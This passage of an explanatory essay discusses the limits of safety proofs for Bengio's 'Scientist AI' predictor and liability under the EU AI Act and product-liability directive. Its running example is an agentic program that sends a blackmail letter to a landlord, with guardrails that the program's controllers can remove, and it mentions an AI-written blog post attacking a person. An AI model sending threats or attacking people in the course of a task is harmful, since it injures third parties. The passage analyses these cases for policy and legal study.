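The safety of an agentic system built on the predictor also depends on things outside the predictor. In such a system, a surrounding program receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. It could ask the predictor which of ten letters would be most likely to make the landlord pay, then send that letter. The predictor could give accurate and honest probabilities for all ten and still rank the blackmail letter highest. The guardrail would stop the letter only if the designers had specified blackmail as a harm, and anyone who controlled the program could remove the guardrail. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore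 treats Scientist AI as one component of a wider system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

So the proof doesn't show that a product containing the predictor is safe, and Bengio and colleagues don't claim that it does. It could still help an investigator. If the proof's assumptions held and the product sent a blackmail letter, a hidden goal in the predictor would be an unlikely cause, so the investigator could concentrate on the program around it and the people who wrote its instructions.

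### Foreseeable misuse and unintended actions in law

The European Union's AI Act uses "misuse" in a sense close to porby's. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition doesn't require malice. If a company sells an assistant only for drafting letters and the tenant connects it to her email so that it can send them, she has misused it in this sense, even though she meant no harm. Her use would be the intended one if the company advertised an assistant that sends email.

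Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must assess the dangers of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, so they can't dismiss a danger just because the manual forbids the use that causes it. This is close to Farquhar's suggested category of negligent harm, since foresight matters even when nobody wanted the harm. But the high-risk class mainly covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so an ordinary email assistant would usually fall outside it. The Act has been in force since August 2024. Its main high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the kinds of high-risk uses listed above.

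The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Act's preamble mentions both intentional misuse and unintended problems of control, so these providers have to consider both, however an incident is later classified.

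None of this gives the landlord his money back, which is a matter for other laws, including a revised EU directive on product liability that covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive deals with injury, damaged property and lost data, so it probably wouldn't cover a payment made under threat.

A legislature could address liability more directly, for example by making developers liable whenever an unintended action of their model harms a third party.

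The landlord is a third party, and neither the tenant nor the developer intended the threat, so such a rule would seem to cover his loss. Whether it also covers the second user's letter depends on whose intention "unintended" refers to. If it refers to the developer's, the developer could be liable even though a malicious user asked for the letter. If it refers to the user's, the developer could escape liability by showing that the user wanted blackmail. Developers would then have a financial reason to describe incidents as misuse, and they would often hold the conversation records that could prove it.

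Scott Shambaugh would face the same uncertainty if he sued over the blog post that attacked him. A court would have to decide whether the attack was unintended and which of several developers should pay.
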